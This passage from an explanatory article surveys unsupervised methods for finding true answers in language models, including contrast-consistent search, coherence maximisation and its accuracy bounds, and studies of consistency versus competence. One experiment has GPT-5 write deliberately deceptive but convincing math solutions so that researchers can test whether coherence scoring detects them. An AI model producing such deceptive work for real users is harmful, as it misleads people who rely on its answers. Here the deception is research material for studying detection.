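Ordinary training doesn't fully meet the other assumptions either. The set of models that a fixed-size neural network can represent is generally not convex, and a developer sees only a sample of users' questions. The model must also stay near the original, because penalizing disagreement alone allows degenerate solutions. The paper is theoretical, so experiments are still needed to test whether practical training comes close enough to these conditions.

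### Looking for truth inside a model

Many consistent sets of answers are possible, and a developer without an answer key needs some way to choose the true one. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it in the model's internal numbers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises

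[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. The method uses no labels and does not change the model.

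The loss is zero for any probe that labels exactly one statement in each pair true. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign these labels, and only one is correct for every question. Reversing all of a perfect probe's labels also gives a loss of zero. The probe's simplicity rules out most of these assignments, because it can use only features that are easy to read from the model's internal numbers. But such a feature could represent what most people believe, or what a character in the text believes, instead of what is true.

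One irrelevant feature is whether the statement ends in "yes" or "no", which differs in every pair. Contrast-consistent search removes that difference before training the probe, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

### Answers that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, introduced by Wen and colleagues in 2025, uses a stronger test than agreement between a statement and its negation. It searches for labels that make each other predictable. A program gives each question a provisional label and measures the probability the model assigns to that label when the prompt contains all the other questions and their labels. It then changes labels step by step to raise the total across all questions. If most labels follow a rule the model has learned, such as whether a calculation is correct,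 the model will assign a low probability to a label that breaks the rule.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), this method has matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Calculating the score takes a lot of computation, which restricts the method to questions with a few possible answers. As with contrast-consistent search, the labels can also follow a rule other than truth. Labels for which of two essays is longer might be as predictable as labels for which is better argued, and labels would be very predictable if every statement were marked "true".

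Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods can improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

χ = Σ log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability of one answer given the questions and answers before it. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first pair has a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, and the second has a coherence of log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent, although more people put mustard (35%) than mayonnaise (30%) on burgers. This definition covers far more than paraphrases, because the answer to any question can help predict the answer to another.

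The negative of χ is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the answers, given what the model expects. Qiu and colleagues use this to bound how far accuracy on all questions can differ from accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with known answers. With probability 1 − δ,

difference ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Suppose a developer knows the correct answers to 1,000 questions and wants 95% confidence. If a model's set of answers has a coherence of −100, its accuracy on those questions is within 32 percentage points of its accuracy on all questions. If the coherence is −20, the two are within 15 points. The developer therefore needs fewer correct answers to check a more coherent set, but still needs some to tell whether the model's answers are true.

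Coherence also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when these probabilities match the process that generates the correct answers as closely as possible. They argue that a pretrained model is the best practical approximation because it has learned from so much text. But such a model may also assign a high probability to a set of answers that contains a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

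The paper acknowledges that the theorem shows only that the method maximises a worst-case lower bound, so another method could still work better on typical questions. It also offers only a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument, about when maximising coherence alone gives the same result as also fitting known answers.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and then deceptive solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another, the honest solutions scored higher.

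Another experiment used coherence to improve Llama 3.2 1B's answers to 100 school mathematics problems. In each of 40 rounds, the model re-answered some problems with its current answers to others in the prompt. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best of four settings. Picking the most accurate round of each run gave an average of 45.9%, but that requires an answer key. On separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt.

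The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with a different prompt, so part of the gain may come from bringing out an ability that the original prompt didn't. Neither experiment tests what happens when the model's errors support one another, as they might if one misconception affects many answers. The deceptive solutions may have been easier to detect because each contained its own invented error. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare coherence with other methods of the same kind using equal computing power.

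### Whether consistent models are more competent

Such methods suit philosophical questions because these have no agreed answer key. Oesterheld tested whether models that rate reworded critiques consistently also rate critiques well. He approved 398 rewrites by hand and compared each model's inconsistency, corrected for sampling noise, with how often it ranked critiques in the wrong order. A positive correlation means that less consistent models made more errors.

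| What varied | Number compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Prompt and temperature, Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The correlation across models excludes one outlier, Qwen3-30B, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next model but had a low error rate. Including it reduces the correlation to 0.19 (p = 0.30). A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is almost the same with the outlier (0.35) as without it (0.36). There were also exceptions in the other direction, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent.

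Comparing different models doesn't show that consistency causes competence, since a more capable model may be better at both. Oesterheld therefore considers the tests within a single model more important. Choosing a prompt for its consistency is a crude form of training for consistency. If the relationship is linear and both measures are roughly normally distributed, choosing the most consistent of 116 prompts at a correlation of 0.24 would reduce the error by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. At the correlation found for Haiku 3, the reduction would be close to zero. Both measures were noisy for each prompt, which may have hidden a stronger relationship, but Haiku 3 is no longer available for further tests.

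Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite relationship for another kind of consistency. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line in a football stadium and then denied that the line had all of them. They tested 491 concepts and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

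They compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on a standard medical test, models that were more self-consistent reproduced more of the mistakes (p = 0.036). The estimated effect is moderate. A rise in consistency from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a 20% rate to about 24%.

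This relationship holds only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes related to that concept (p = 0.66). The evidence therefore comes from differences among just ten models. The relationship also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that incomplete reasoning resembles a common kind of medical mistake, such as giving sensible advice without saying when to seek urgent care.

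The paper also acknowledges that its tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve. A model that approves whatever it has just written will often look consistent and will also overlook its own mistakes. The study is weak evidence that consistency makes models worse, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as an independent check.

### When agreement is evidence

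The value of agreement depends on how easily two wrong answers can match. Let a be the accuracy of each of two answers, and let m be the chance that two wrong answers are the same. If the errors are independent, the probability that matching answers are right is

P(right | match) = a² / [a² + (1 − a)²m]

The table gives this probability for two levels of accuracy. In the first row, each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 20 possibilities, so m = 0.05. With only two options, all wrong answers match, so m = 1. In the last row, the second answer always repeats the first, so the errors aren't independent.

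| How the errors arise | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 20 possible wrong answers | 99% | 79% |
| Independent, two options | 84% | 16% |
| The second answer repeats the first | 70% | 30% |

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right when errors are varied and independent, as they may be when a model guesses at an obscure date. If a misconception produces the same error under every wording, further agreement adds no evidence. When there are only two options and most answers are wrong, agreement between two answers makes them less likely to be right. Errors are more likely to be independent across different models, or models that use different documents, than across repeated samples from one model. Different models may still have learned the same misconception.

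A developer can use questions with known answers to measure how often matching answers are right. Suppose a model gives matching answers to five wordings of each of 200 such questions, and its answers are right for 170 of them. Matching answers to similar questions should be right about 85% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points. The estimate may not hold for another subject, especially one with more popular misconceptions. The developer also has to repeat the measurement after training the model for consistency, because wrong answers may then match more often.
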